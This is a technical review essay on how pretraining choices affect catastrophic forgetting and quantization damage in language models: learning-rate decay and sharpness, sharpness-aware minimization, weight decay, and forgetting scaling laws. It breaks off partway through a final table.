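All the language models in which Springer and colleagues found growing forgetting were trained with learning rates that fell towards the end of the run. Rofin and colleagues argue that this decay, more than the token count, makes models fragile. In their account, a lower learning rate lets the weights settle in sharper regions of the loss, and models in those regions forget more during fine-tuning. Extra tokens would then do harm mainly because developers usually train on the last of them at a low learning rate.

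### How the learning rate limits curvature

The argument starts from how gradient descent behaves in a valley. Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hx², where x is the distance from the lowest point and h is the curvature. The slope is hx, so one step at learning rate η moves the weight from x to

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

The table shows one step for a weight that starts one unit from the lowest point.

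| ηh | Distance moved | New position | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −36% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | −100% |
| 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.8 | −36% |
| 2.2 | 2.2 | −1.2 | +44% |

If ηh is above 2, every step lands further away than the last, and the weights leave the valley. Training at a learning rate of η can therefore settle only where the curvature is below about 2/η. A network's sharpness is its curvature in the direction where it curves most. Cohen and colleagues (2021), whose work Rofin's team build on, found that gradient descent gradually raises the sharpness to this limit. The sharpness then oscillates around the limit, which is called the edge of stability. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the limit is 10,000. Cutting the rate to a tenth raises the limit to 100,000, so the sharpness can grow again.

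Language models may not follow this pattern exactly. They train on random batches, usually see each text only once, and use optimizers such as AdamW that rescale the step for each weight, so the 2/η limit doesn't apply directly. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has definitively shown the same dynamics in language models. But their main prediction, that sharpness rises when the learning rate falls, can be tested without knowing the exact limit.

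### Sharpness and forgetting in public checkpoints

Calculating the steepest curvature of a model with billions of parameters takes too much compute, so the team used a proxy. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ to the weights and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed on a sample of about 4,000 texts:

estimated sharpness = average KL(predictions with noise, predictions without noise)

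KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. In a 14-million-parameter model, small enough that its true sharpness could be calculated, the proxy and the true value rose and fell together throughout pretraining.

The proxy is similar to the noise test that Springer's team used, but it measures changes in predictions instead of loss. Like that test, it depends more on the average curvature than on the steepest. It therefore measures sensitivity directly, but it is informative about the 2/η limit only if average and steepest curvature rise together, as they apparently did in the 14-million-parameter model.

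Estimated sharpness increased during the pretraining of five public models. SmolLM3-3B, from Hugging Face, and Apertus-8B, from a Swiss project, are the most informative because both used a warmup-stable-decay schedule. In both, sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and jumped when the decay began.

SmolLM3 trained at a constant learning rate for about 10 trillion of its 11 trillion tokens. By the end of that phase it had seen about 3,300 tokens per parameter, compared with 2,600 to 3,100 for OLMo-1B at the end of its run. If a high ratio of tokens to parameters were enough to make a model sensitive, SmolLM3's sharpness should have risen well before the decay.

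Rofin and colleagues then fine-tuned checkpoints on Anthropic-HH for 500 steps at fixed learning rates and measured how much average accuracy fell on six general benchmarks. At high fine-tuning learning rates, later checkpoints lost more accuracy. In SmolLM3, the accuracy loss jumped just where the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Fine-tuning on Tulu 3, a newer version of the TULU instruction data, gave similar results.

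These results show greater forgetting but not necessarily catastrophic overtraining, because decay also improves the base model. Developers also often change the training data when they start the decay, so the effects of the two changes can be hard to separate in public checkpoints. The OLMo 2 team, for example, combined a steep final decay with a switch to higher-quality text.

### Why small fine-tuning steps forget less

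A high learning rate in fine-tuning might cause more forgetting simply because the model learns more of the new task. To check this, Rofin's team fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) at several constant rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models fine-tuned at lower rates still kept more of their general ability.

The valley example suggests a reason. A step with ηh = 0.2 and a step with ηh = 1.8 both cut the loss by 36%, but the longer step moves the weight nine times as far. The team saw something similar in individual fine-tuning steps of OLMo-1B. As they lengthened a step, each increase reduced the fine-tuning loss by less, while the model's internal representations kept drifting in proportion to the step's length. Many short steps therefore reach the same loss with less drift than a few long ones.

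At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, later checkpoints behaved much like earlier checkpoints at a higher rate. The valley formula predicts this because the outcome depends only on the product ηh, so doubling the curvature h has the same effect as doubling the rate η. A developer could therefore offset some of the effect of a model's sharpness by fine-tuning at a lower rate. Rofin and colleagues recommend the smallest rate that doesn't reduce performance on the target task, but they compared models by training loss and didn't measure how forgetting trades off against performance on new examples of the task.

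### A direct test that failed

Rofin and colleagues say they can't claim that decay causes sharpness, because most of their evidence is correlational. They did run an experiment in which they trained two copies of a SmolLM3 checkpoint from the constant-rate phase for another 2,000 steps. They kept the learning rate at 2 × 10⁻⁴ for one copy and lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps for the other. The two copies had similar sharpness throughout, and if anything it fell slightly.

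The paper suggests that the run was too short, or that switching to a different pretraining dataset disturbed the result. The decay covered about 2 billion tokens, compared with about 1 trillion in the original SmolLM3 run, so this experiment is weak evidence against the paper's account. Stronger evidence for or against it has to come from models that other teams trained with and without decay.

### Pretraining without decay

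Yano and colleagues pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters using seven learning-rate schedules. One held the rate constant after warmup. The others used linear, cosine or warmup-stable-decay schedules that ended at zero or 10% of the peak rate. According to the paper, the smaller models trained on 350 billion tokens and the larger ones on 500 billion, but the listed step count and batch size imply about twice as many for the larger models.

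The team then fine-tuned every model on Tulu 3, trying a range of learning rates and keeping the one with the best AlpacaEval score. They averaged each fine-tuned model's scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

They also added mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller set of high-quality text, and measured the average score on seven tests. Finally, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 2 trillion tokens, or about 2,000 per parameter. The table compares the result from a constant learning rate throughout with the best result from any schedule that included decay.

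| Model and training | Difference in loss before fine-tuning | Difference in average score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, 350 billion tokens | +0.071 | +0.3 points |
| 8B, 500 billion tokens | +0.127 | +1.1 points |
| 1B, with mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 points |
| 8B, with mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 points |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 points |
| 1B, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 points |

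The constant schedule gave a worse loss before fine-tuning and a better average afterwards in all six settings. The differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs, but the same schedule is unlikely to come first every time by chance.

These runs also provide the comparison that Rofin's team lacked. The 1-billion-parameter models had the same architecture, data and number of tokens, but the decayed ones ended two to three times as sharp as the constant-rate one, which is good evidence that decay raises sharpness. Yano and colleagues measured sharpness as the sum of curvatures in all directions, which is close to what the noise proxy measures.

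Whether sharpness caused the lower scores after fine-tuning is less certain. Sharpness and score correlated at −0.71 across the schedules, but with seven models, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The best learning rates for fine-tuning fit the sharpness explanation better. For the 1-billion-parameter models trained on 350 billion tokens, the best rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ after the constant schedule and 1 × 10⁻⁴ after each of the six schedules with decay, as expected if decayed models tolerate only smaller steps.

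Another possible explanation is that the constant-rate models did better because they gained the benefits of decay while learning the target task. The team lowered the learning rate to zero during fine-tuning, and this was those models' first decay. Repeating the fine-tuning at a constant rate would help show how much this matters.

### How much of the benefit is less forgetting?

The average after fine-tuning combines learning and retention, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean less forgetting. MMLU comes closest to a test of retained knowledge. In the basic setting, the best decayed models scored 36.7% on it at 1 billion parameters and 43.7% at 8 billion, slightly above the constant-rate models' 35.9% and 42.7%. The constant-rate models made up the difference on the other tests. Because Yano and colleagues don't report MMLU before fine-tuning, we can't calculate how much each model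 forgot.

The 8-billion-parameter models that went through mid-training allow a more direct comparison on GSM8K math problems. All the models in this table were pretrained at a constant learning rate, and the best fine-tuning learning rate for both was 1 × 10⁻⁶.

| Learning rate in mid-training | GSM8K before fine-tuning | GSM8K after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 52.8% | 54.7% |
| Decayed to zero | 53.9% | 34.5% |

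The decayed model's score fell 19 points after fine-tuning, while the other model's rose 2. The test also changed, from eight worked examples in the prompt to one. The decayed model may have depended more on the examples, so the gap in scores may overstate the difference in forgetting.

The benefit was also concentrated in GSM8K. On the other six tests, the constant-rate model averaged 43.0 and the model with decay in mid-training averaged 43.5. Decay therefore seems to have harmed mathematics in particular, and the overall average makes the harm look broader than it was.

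### The same dispute over rounding weights

Researchers had already argued about tokens and schedules in work on quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. Quantizing to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 values available within its group. Rounding changes the weights without teaching the model anything, so it resembles the noise test more than fine-tuning.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained models with 30 to 220 million non-embedding parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens and fitted this formula to the rise in loss after rounding:

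rise in loss = C × D^a / N^b × e^(−P/c)

Here P is the number of bits and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponents a and b were similar, so the damage depended mostly on tokens per parameter. When the model was rounded to few enough bits, more pretraining eventually made it worse. Two members of this team later worked with Springer on the study of overtrained models.

All the main runs used a cosine schedule, and Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that this confounded the result. They found that in SmolLM3, the relative rise in loss after rounding grew early in training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, then spiked when the learning rate decayed. In the OLMo 2 models, the rise similarly grew gradually during the slow cosine decay and sharply during the steep final decay.

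Some public models were less regular. Amber's rounding error rose sharply around a brief spike in its validation loss, for reasons the team couldn't identify. Apertus had large, fluctuating errors from the start, even though Rofin's noise proxy for it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues therefore trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate on up to 100 billion tokens. At several points, they started a separate branch in which they lowered the rate to zero. The branches ended after 12 to 100 billion tokens, or about 75 to 625 per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits did similar damage to every branch, despite the eightfold difference in tokens.

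The curvature of the loss, summed over all directions, also stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during decay. A change of data can't explain the jump, because each decay branch started from the constant-rate run and used the same training corpus.

The team also checked whether the size of the weights might explain the jump during decay, which is a concern with any test that adds noise of fixed size. They switched to an optimizer that changes the size of the weights and gradients, and rounding did almost the same damage. This makes weight size a less likely explanation.

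In a repeat of Kumar's design with cosine schedules, damage again grew with tokens. With warmup-stable-decay schedules, damage stayed constant in the 160-million-parameter model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter one. So the schedule had a large effect, but changing it didn't entirely remove the effect of token count. Damage also rose slightly while the learning rate was constant.

The low loss that decay produces doesn't itself seem to cause the damage. When the team kept the learning rate constant and averaged the last five checkpoints, saved 500 steps apart, the averaged model had a lower loss than the constant-rate model and lay in a flatter region of the loss landscape. After rounding to 3 bits, it did better than all the decayed models. Before rounding, however, averaging improved the model less than decay did, so a developer who doesn't plan to modify the model may still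 prefer decay.

### What decay can explain

Learning-rate decay accounts well for the timing of the jumps in SmolLM3, and it may also help explain the OLMo results. OLMo-1B declined at the end of its run, after its learning rate had fallen. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-2-7B was partway through its planned cosine schedule, and its learning rate was still about 41% of the peak, assuming the schedule was to end at 10% of the peak. The larger model may have shown no decline at that point because its learning rate was still high, rather than because it had more parameters.

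Learning-rate decay is a harder explanation to apply to the small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch. Every run ended at a learning rate of zero, yet the damage from noise increased each time the token budget doubled, so a difference in the final learning rate can't be the reason.

A weaker version of the decay explanation might still hold, because the longer runs also spent more time at low learning rates. In Springer's shortest run, the rate was below a tenth of its peak for about 0.7 billion tokens, compared with about 24 billion in the longest. When the rate is near zero, the 2/η limit is too high to constrain the curvature, which might then depend on how long training continues. The number of tokens would then still matter, at least the number processed at low rates.

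The 160-million-parameter experiment seems to be evidence against an effect of token count, since longer training didn't increase the damage after decay. The training may have been too short to show an increase, as it stopped at 625 tokens per parameter, whereas Springer's 30M model reached 4,267. The length of the decay could also matter. The paper describes the decay as both 1,900 steps and 10% of the run, but 10% of the full 190,000-step run would be 19,000 steps, so it is unclear whether longer runs also had longer decays.

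A better test would take checkpoints at several token counts from one run with a constant learning rate, decay the rate over the same number of steps from each, and fine-tune the resulting models. If forgetting were the same in every model, the earlier tokens would be harmless. If it increased with the token count, decay could not be the whole explanation.

Results from Yano and colleagues hint that token count has an effect even without decay. On the constant schedule, the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens had a higher benchmark average before fine-tuning than the one trained on 350 billion (60.7 against 58.0). After fine-tuning, it scored lower on both MMLU (34.5 against 35.9) and TruthfulQA (38.7 against 43.4). Its best fine-tuning learning rate was also lower, at 1 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 3 × 10⁻⁴.

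With or without learning-rate decay, the models scored lower on both tests after the longer pretraining. This is only suggestive, because the longer runs used batches four times as large. Their validation losses were also higher than those of the shorter runs, which suggests that the validation text or the training data differed.

Learning-rate decay can't explain every loss of plasticity, because the models that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained became worse at learning Vietnamese without any decay. Decay might still make such a loss worse. Their results don't contradict the claim that decay increases forgetting, since they didn't measure forgetting.

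### Two meanings of plasticity

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity", meaning that the models change more readily, both learning new features and losing old ones. This is closer to sensitivity than to plasticity as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured it, which is the ability to learn. The description therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that long pretraining reduces plasticity.

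A model can learn less from fine-tuning even though its weights change more. In the valley example, suppose longer pretraining doubles the curvature, so that ηh rises from 0.9 to 1.8 at the same fine-tuning learning rate. The weight now moves twice as far in one step, but the loss falls by 36% instead of 99% because the step overshoots. The model is now more sensitive and, at that learning rate, less plastic. Halving the learning rate would restore the 99% reduction.

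Overshooting is therefore a loss of plasticity that a developer can fix by fine-tuning more gently. It probably doesn't explain the decline on Vietnamese if sharpness stays as steady at a constant learning rate in those models as it did in SmolLM3. Measuring the sharpness of those checkpoints and repeating the Vietnamese test at several learning rates would show whether they overshot.

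## Changing the pretraining recipe at a fixed size and token count

How much a model forgets during fine-tuning depends on the optimizer settings used in pretraining, as well as on the model's size and its pretraining tokens. Watts and colleagues changed the optimizer and its learning rate, while Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, changed how strongly the optimizer pulls weights towards zero. In both sets of experiments, the same fine-tuning gave different results.

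### Sharpness-aware minimization

Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). *Revisiting Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Model Tuning* (2024) applies it during fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. Watts and colleagues apply it during pretraining, so that the weights already lie in a flat region when fine-tuning begins.

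An ordinary training step computes the gradient g on a batch of text and moves the weights downhill. SAM first moves them a short distance ρ uphill, to a point where the loss on that batch is higher:

θ̃ = θ + ρ g/‖g‖

SAM then computes a second gradient at θ̃, returns to θ, and gives the second gradient to AdamW, which updates the weights as usual. SAM is designed to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the weights, not just the loss at the weights. Every step needs two gradient calculations, so training takes about twice as much compute.

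The two-weight loss ½yx², with y above zero, shows how this leads to flatter regions. The loss is zero at x = 0 for any y, and y is the curvature across the valley. At x = 0.001 and y = 40, the gradient for y is ½x², or 0.0000005, so a plain gradient step hardly changes the curvature. With ρ = 0.05, SAM first moves x to 0.051, where the gradient for y is 0.0013, about 2,600 times as large. The step then lowers y, which makes the valley flatter.

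Watts and colleagues set SAM's perturbation radius, ρ, to 0.05 for the whole network. Spread evenly over 60 million weights, this would move each weight by about 6 millionths. A single AdamW fine-tuning step at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ moves a weight about 60 times as far. SAM should therefore reduce forgetting only if regions that are flat at this scale are also flatter over the distances fine-tuning covers.

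### Forgetting at equal fine-tuning loss

The team pretrained models with nominal sizes of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens of web text, or 100 to 3,200 tokens per parameter. The 20M count can't include the embedding table, which has 25.7 million weights, so counting embeddings would lower that model's tokens per parameter. The team chose the learning rates that gave AdamW the lowest pretraining loss and reused them for SAM, a choice that favours AdamW.

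They fine-tuned each model on five datasets: StarCoder (programs), GSM8K and StackMathQA (mathematics), Tülu-3 (instructions) and MusicPile (text about music). They tried 43 learning rates and used at most 10 million tokens per dataset. This gave them a learning-forgetting frontier for each model.

SAM gave a better frontier at all three sizes. When the 60M model trained on 192 billion tokens was fine-tuned on StarCoder to the same fine-tuning loss, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 with AdamW, or 80% less forgetting with SAM. SAM's base models had a similar or slightly worse pretraining loss. The gains were largest on StarCoder and MusicPile and smallest on Tülu-3, possibly because Tülu-3 is closest to the pretraining text, as the team suggests.

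SAM also reduced the damage from random noise and from rounding weights to 4 bits. At 24 billion tokens, rounding raised the 60M model's loss by 0.08 with SAM and 0.14 with AdamW. At the largest budgets, the rise was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW. The noise was proportional to the size of each layer's weights, so SAM's advantage doesn't come simply from larger weights.

### How the advantage changes with tokens and size

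On StarCoder, the gap between AdamW and SAM in the 60M model widened as pretraining grew from 12 to 192 billion tokens. The AdamW models became more sensitive with each increase in tokens, as Springer and colleagues had found in their small models, while SAM limited the rise in sensitivity.

Part of that growth may come from the learning rate. The best peak rate for pretraining loss falls as runs get longer, so the 60M model's peak rate was 1 × 10⁻³ at 12 billion tokens and 3 × 10⁻⁴ at 192 billion. Watts and colleagues found separately that lower peak rates make forgetting worse. SAM and AdamW used the same rate at each budget, so the comparison between them is unaffected. But the change in AdamW's forgetting from one budget to the next could reflect both the token count and the learning rate.

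The comparison across sizes has the same problem. With about 800 tokens per parameter, SAM improved the frontier at 20, 60 and 150 million parameters, and by more in the two larger models. But the peak learning rate was ten times lower in the largest model than in the smallest. This may have made the larger AdamW models more fragile, leaving more room for SAM to improve on them. Still, there is no sign that the benefit disappears over this range of sizes.

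### Is the SAM model only undertrained?

SAM might simply train more slowly than AdamW. If so, a SAM model trained on 192 billion tokens could resemble an AdamW model stopped much earlier, before it became fragile, and a developer could get the same benefit by training with AdamW for less time.

To test whether SAM only slowed training down, the team compared 60M models with the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning. They set a fine-tuning loss that every model could reach, and recorded the lowest pretraining loss at which each model reached it. The SAM models ended with a lower pretraining loss than the AdamW models that started from the same loss. If SAM had only slowed training down, both would have ended at the same loss.

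On StarCoder, MusicPile and StackMathQA, AdamW models began to do worse after fine-tuning once their base loss had fallen to about 3.43, while SAM models kept improving over the whole range tested. SAM lowers the pretraining loss no faster than AdamW, so at equal loss its models had generally trained on at least as many tokens. Less pretraining therefore can't explain why they forgot less.

This comparison doesn't account for compute. Training with SAM on 96 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training with AdamW on 192 billion. The team's token budgets double from one run to the next, so their existing models would allow a comparison at equal compute. For models as overtrained as these, it would probably favour SAM on StarCoder, because the additional tokens made the AdamW models more fragile.

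### Higher peaks and shorter decays

A higher learning rate should also lead training to flatter regions, because it lowers the 2/η limit on curvature. This doesn't require a second gradient.

Watts and colleagues trained the 60M model on 192 billion tokens at five peak learning rates between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻³. The base model's loss was lowest at 3 × 10⁻⁴. But after fine-tuning on StarCoder, the frontier improved with each increase in the peak rate, up to 3 × 10⁻³, ten times the best rate for the base model. The pattern was the same with cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules.

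They then varied the length of the final decay in a warmup-stable-decay schedule, keeping the final learning rate at 10% of the peak. Decaying over the last 20% of training (about 38 billion tokens) gave the best base model, but decaying over the last 5% (about 10 billion tokens) gave the best frontier. This was the shortest decay they tried, so an even shorter one may be better, and removing decay altogether helped in experiments by Yano and colleagues.

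Longer learning-rate decay could account for some of the harm that seems to come from extra tokens in the small models that Springer and colleagues trained from scratch. Their longer runs spent more time at low learning rates. In the decay results for the 60M model, more training at low rates made forgetting worse even though every run ended at the same rate.

### Did the models become flatter?

Watts and colleagues measured the curvature of the pretraining loss along the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights, using the 60M models fine-tuned on StarCoder at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. The curvature rose with pretraining tokens under both AdamW and SAM, but with SAM it was lower at every token budget and rose more slowly. Among AdamW models trained on 192 billion tokens, the curvature fell with each increase in the peak learning rate.

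The team concludes that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights, not by making the weights move less. This is plausible, but fine-tuning may move each base model in a different direction, so the measurement reflects both the base model and its fine-tuning. Comparing the distances directly would show whether the weights of SAM models also moved less.

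Lower curvature went with less forgetting in these experiments, but curvature is a poor guide to how much a model will forget. When the team estimated forgetting from the curvature and distance of each fine-tuning run, the estimate was usually too high. The error grew with the fine-tuning rate and the number of pretraining tokens, and was larger for AdamW than for SAM. Springer and colleagues had found that such estimates were too low for their 30M models. The two teams used different models and data, and the loss may well curve differently along their fine-tuning paths.

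### SAM at the end of a run

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* that using SAM for only the last few passes through the data gave minima nearly as flat as using it throughout training. Watts and colleagues tried this in language models by training the 60M model with AdamW and switching to SAM for the final decay, the last 10% of the run. This recovered much of the benefit of full SAM and added about 10% to the compute instead of 100%.

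They also tried SAM on a much larger model, OLMo-2-1B, which had already processed 4 trillion tokens, or about 4,000 per parameter at its nominal size. They trained one copy with AdamW and one with SAM, each for another 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, while lowering the learning rate. Before fine-tuning, the AdamW copy averaged 43.2 on ten general tests and the SAM copy 42.9.

At matched fine-tuning loss, the average fell 31% less with SAM after fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems with solutions. It fell 22% less on StackMathQA and 35% less on Tülu-3. The paper's results section describes the SAM model as more robust on all four datasets, but its conclusion says SAM did not reduce forgetting on the fourth, MusicPile.

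The MetaMath figure also does not measure forgetting alone. According to Han and colleagues, MetaMath contains questions adapted from GSM8K's training set, and GSM8K is one of the ten tests. A model's average could therefore fall less because the model learned GSM8K better or because it forgot less of everything else.

After rounding to 4 bits, the SAM model lost 40% less of its average score. The table separates GSM8K from the other tests.

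| Test scores | AdamW, before rounding | AdamW, 4-bit | SAM, before rounding | SAM, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tests | 43.2 | 38.9 | 42.9 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 44.0 | 21.6 | 42.5 | 35.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 43.1 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 41.2 |

GSM8K accounts for about 80% of SAM's lead after rounding. On the other nine tests, the AdamW model lost 2.3 points and the SAM model lost 1.8. Yano and colleagues' comparison of decay in mid-training also depended mostly on GSM8K. GSM8K problems take several steps to solve, and one mistake can make the answer wrong, so small changes to the weights may do more harm there than on multiple-choice questions.

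The 50 billion tokens are about 1.2% of all the tokens the model had processed, so using SAM for them adds little compute to pretraining. But the experiment has only one run per optimizer, and repeating it would show how much the results vary by chance.

### Weight decay

With learning rate η and weight-decay strength λ, AdamW replaces each weight θ with

θ − ηλθ

before it applies the gradient. The usual strength is 0.1. At a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴, each step then removes 0.004% of a weight, and a weight that no longer affected the loss would take about 17,000 steps to halve. With a strength of 1.0, it would take about 1,700. Because the learning rate multiplies the strength, raising the peak rate also makes weights shrink faster, and this may have contributed to the benefit of high peak rates in the 60M model.

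Han and colleagues pretrained models of the Llama-2 and OLMo-2 designs with different strengths of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. Six tasks required step-by-step reasoning about subjects such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one trained the models to refuse harmful requests. The table shows which of the strengths they tried gave the lowest pretraining loss and which gave the highest accuracy after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks.

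| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for pretraining loss | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the usual strength of 0.1 was too weak even for the base model, so some of the gain after fine-tuning may come from a better starting point rather than a greater ability to learn. Han and colleagues say that, for every model, the best strength for the base model differs from the best strength for the fine-tuned one. But the two are the same for the 4-billion-parameter model, for which they tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0.

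The clearest evidence comes from the longer OLMo-2-1B runs. Raising the strength from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss from 2.609 to 2.621 and lowered the base model's accuracy on five general tests from 61% to 60%. At a strength of 1.0, the loss was 2.706 and the accuracy 56%. But after fine-tuning, both models did better on the reasoning tasks than the model with the usual strength. The paper only plots the fine-tuned scores, so the size of this gain is known less precisely than the decline in the base model.

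The strength that gave the best results after fine-tuning fell from 1.0 to 0.3 when OLMo-2-1B trained on seven times as many tokens. This is not surprising, because a given strength has more time to act in a longer run, which lasted about 100,000 steps here instead of 14,000. But the learning-rate schedules also differed, with the longer runs holding the rate constant before lowering it to zero and the shorter ones following a cosine to 10% of the peak. The team tried only four strengths in the longer runs, so the optimum could lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1.0.

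The main experiments used one fine-tuning recipe for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and that recipe might have favored models pretrained with strong weight decay. To check, Han and colleagues took four OLMo-2-1B models from the shorter pretraining runs and fine-tuned them on two datasets, using 27 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Stronger weight decay in pretraining still gave better results when each model used its best combination. It also helped at each of three pretraining learning rates.

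### What weight decay changes inside the model

To test whether information inside the models was easy to read out, Han and colleagues trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the internal representation of a text's last token. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive or what topic a news article covered. With stronger weight decay, they were generally more accurate at every layer, and models with better probe scores usually did better after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may be easier if the distinctions it needs are already present in a simple form. This would be consistent with reuse, but the probes show only that the information is present, not that fine-tuning used it.

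The team also examined two matrices in the attention heads, each a product of weight tables. The query-key matrix determines which earlier positions a head reads from, and the value-projection matrix determines what it carries from them. Each matrix splits into separate channels of different strengths, like the map in the linear network. The team measured the smallest fraction of channels needed to reach 95% of the total strength. If six channels had strengths of 4, 3, 2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the strongest four would be enough, so the fraction would be two thirds.

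With the usual weight decay, the OLMo-2-1B models trained on 20 tokens per parameter used nearly all the channels in both the query-key and value-projection matrices. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halved the fraction used in the query-key matrix but barely changed it in the value-projection matrix. In the Llama-2 models, the value-projection matrix lost most of its channels only at strengths above 1.0, where performance also fell sharply. Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text, so the models had memorised less.

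The two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues analysed can show why weight decay removes channels. A feature of strength s uses a weight of √s in each layer. If weight decay acts as a penalty of μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, which is only approximately true of AdamW, the feature costs μs, and training minimises

(σ − s)² + μs

For a feature with target strength σ, the best strength is σ − μ/2, or zero if σ is below μ/2. With μ = 1, target strengths of 3, 2, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2.5, 1.5, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. The penalty removes the weakest feature and almost removes the next.

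In that network, the damage from random noise is also proportional to s. With the noise from the earlier example, the penalised network ends with a loss of 5.89, compared with 7.10 for the fully trained network without a penalty and 6.65 for the best result from stopping early. So in this simple case, weight decay makes long training safer by removing or shrinking weak features that, under noise, would raise the loss more than they lower it.

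### Learning more and forgetting more

From the linear network, one would expect stronger weight decay to reduce forgetting, but Han and colleagues' results are mixed. They gave the models the same five general tests before and after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. The models that learned the reasoning tasks best also tended to have the highest general scores after fine-tuning, but in some cases they had lost more of their original score.

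One possible reason is that weight decay makes the weights smaller, as Han and colleagues confirmed in the shorter OLMo-2-1B runs. AdamW moves a weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of the weight's size, so the same fine-tuning step changes smaller weights by a larger proportion. That would make the model learn and forget faster. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain in learning, since the gain remained when the team tuned the fine-tuning learning rate for each model, although they tried only three rates.

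Weight decay may therefore have a different effect from SAM. Watts and colleagues showed that SAM reduces forgetting at equal learning, while Han and colleagues mainly showed that weight decay improves learning. Plotting learning-forgetting frontiers for models trained with different strengths of weight decay would show whether it improves the tradeoff or only moves models along the same frontier.

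### How much of the token effect remains

In these experiments, changing only the optimizer, even late in the run, altered how much a model forgot, so it is hard to treat fragility as a direct result of token count. The state of the weights after pretraining is what matters to the fine-tuner, and developers can influence it through the learning rate, the optimizer and probably weight decay.

Token count still matters, because curvature along the fine-tuning direction rose with more pretraining even under SAM. The SAM models may reach their own inflection point beyond 3,200 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the controlled runs. The small commercial models from Liquid AI and Alibaba have at least four times that ratio.

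None of these experiments involved a large model. The largest SAM model had about 1 billion parameters, and the largest in the weight-decay study had 4 billion and was trained on only 20 tokens per parameter. Han and colleagues suggest that for very large or heavily overtrained models, the lower pretraining loss from weak decay may matter more than the plasticity gained from strong decay.

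## What more parameters do when tokens are accounted for

Some researchers report that larger models forget less during fine-tuning, some that they forget more, and some that size makes no consistent difference. In most of these studies, the token count either changed along with model size or was not reported. The OLMo comparison has the same problem, because the 7-billion-parameter model, which showed no decline, was pretrained on far fewer tokens per parameter than OLMo-1B.

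### A forgetting law at about 100 tokens per parameter

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, counting the output embeddings. They fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, program code and emails. The fine-tuning sets held between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and the team replaced up to 5% of each with text from pretraining. In each of the 1,500 runs, they picked the moment when the loss on held-out target text was lowest and measured the pretraining loss there. They fitted this formula:

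L_after = L_before + A × D_ft^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L_before and L_after are the pretraining losses before and after fine-tuning, so everything after L_before in the formula is forgetting. N is the parameter count, D_ft is the number of fine-tuning tokens available, and p is the share of pretraining text in the mixture. A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted separately for each kind of text.

For arXiv papers, A is 1,523, B is 544, E is 0.06, α is 0.74 and β is 0.30. With 9 million fine-tuning tokens and no pretraining text, the formula gives forgetting of 1,523 × 122 / 887,000 + 0.06, or about 0.27, for a 109-million-parameter model. For the 1.27-billion-parameter model, the divisor rises to 5.46 million and forgetting falls to about 0.09. The next table adds the effect of 1% pretraining text and the fine-tuning loss from a second formula the team fitted.

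| | 109M model | 1.27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 12 billion | 100 billion |
| Forgetting, no pretraining text | 0.27 | 0.09 |
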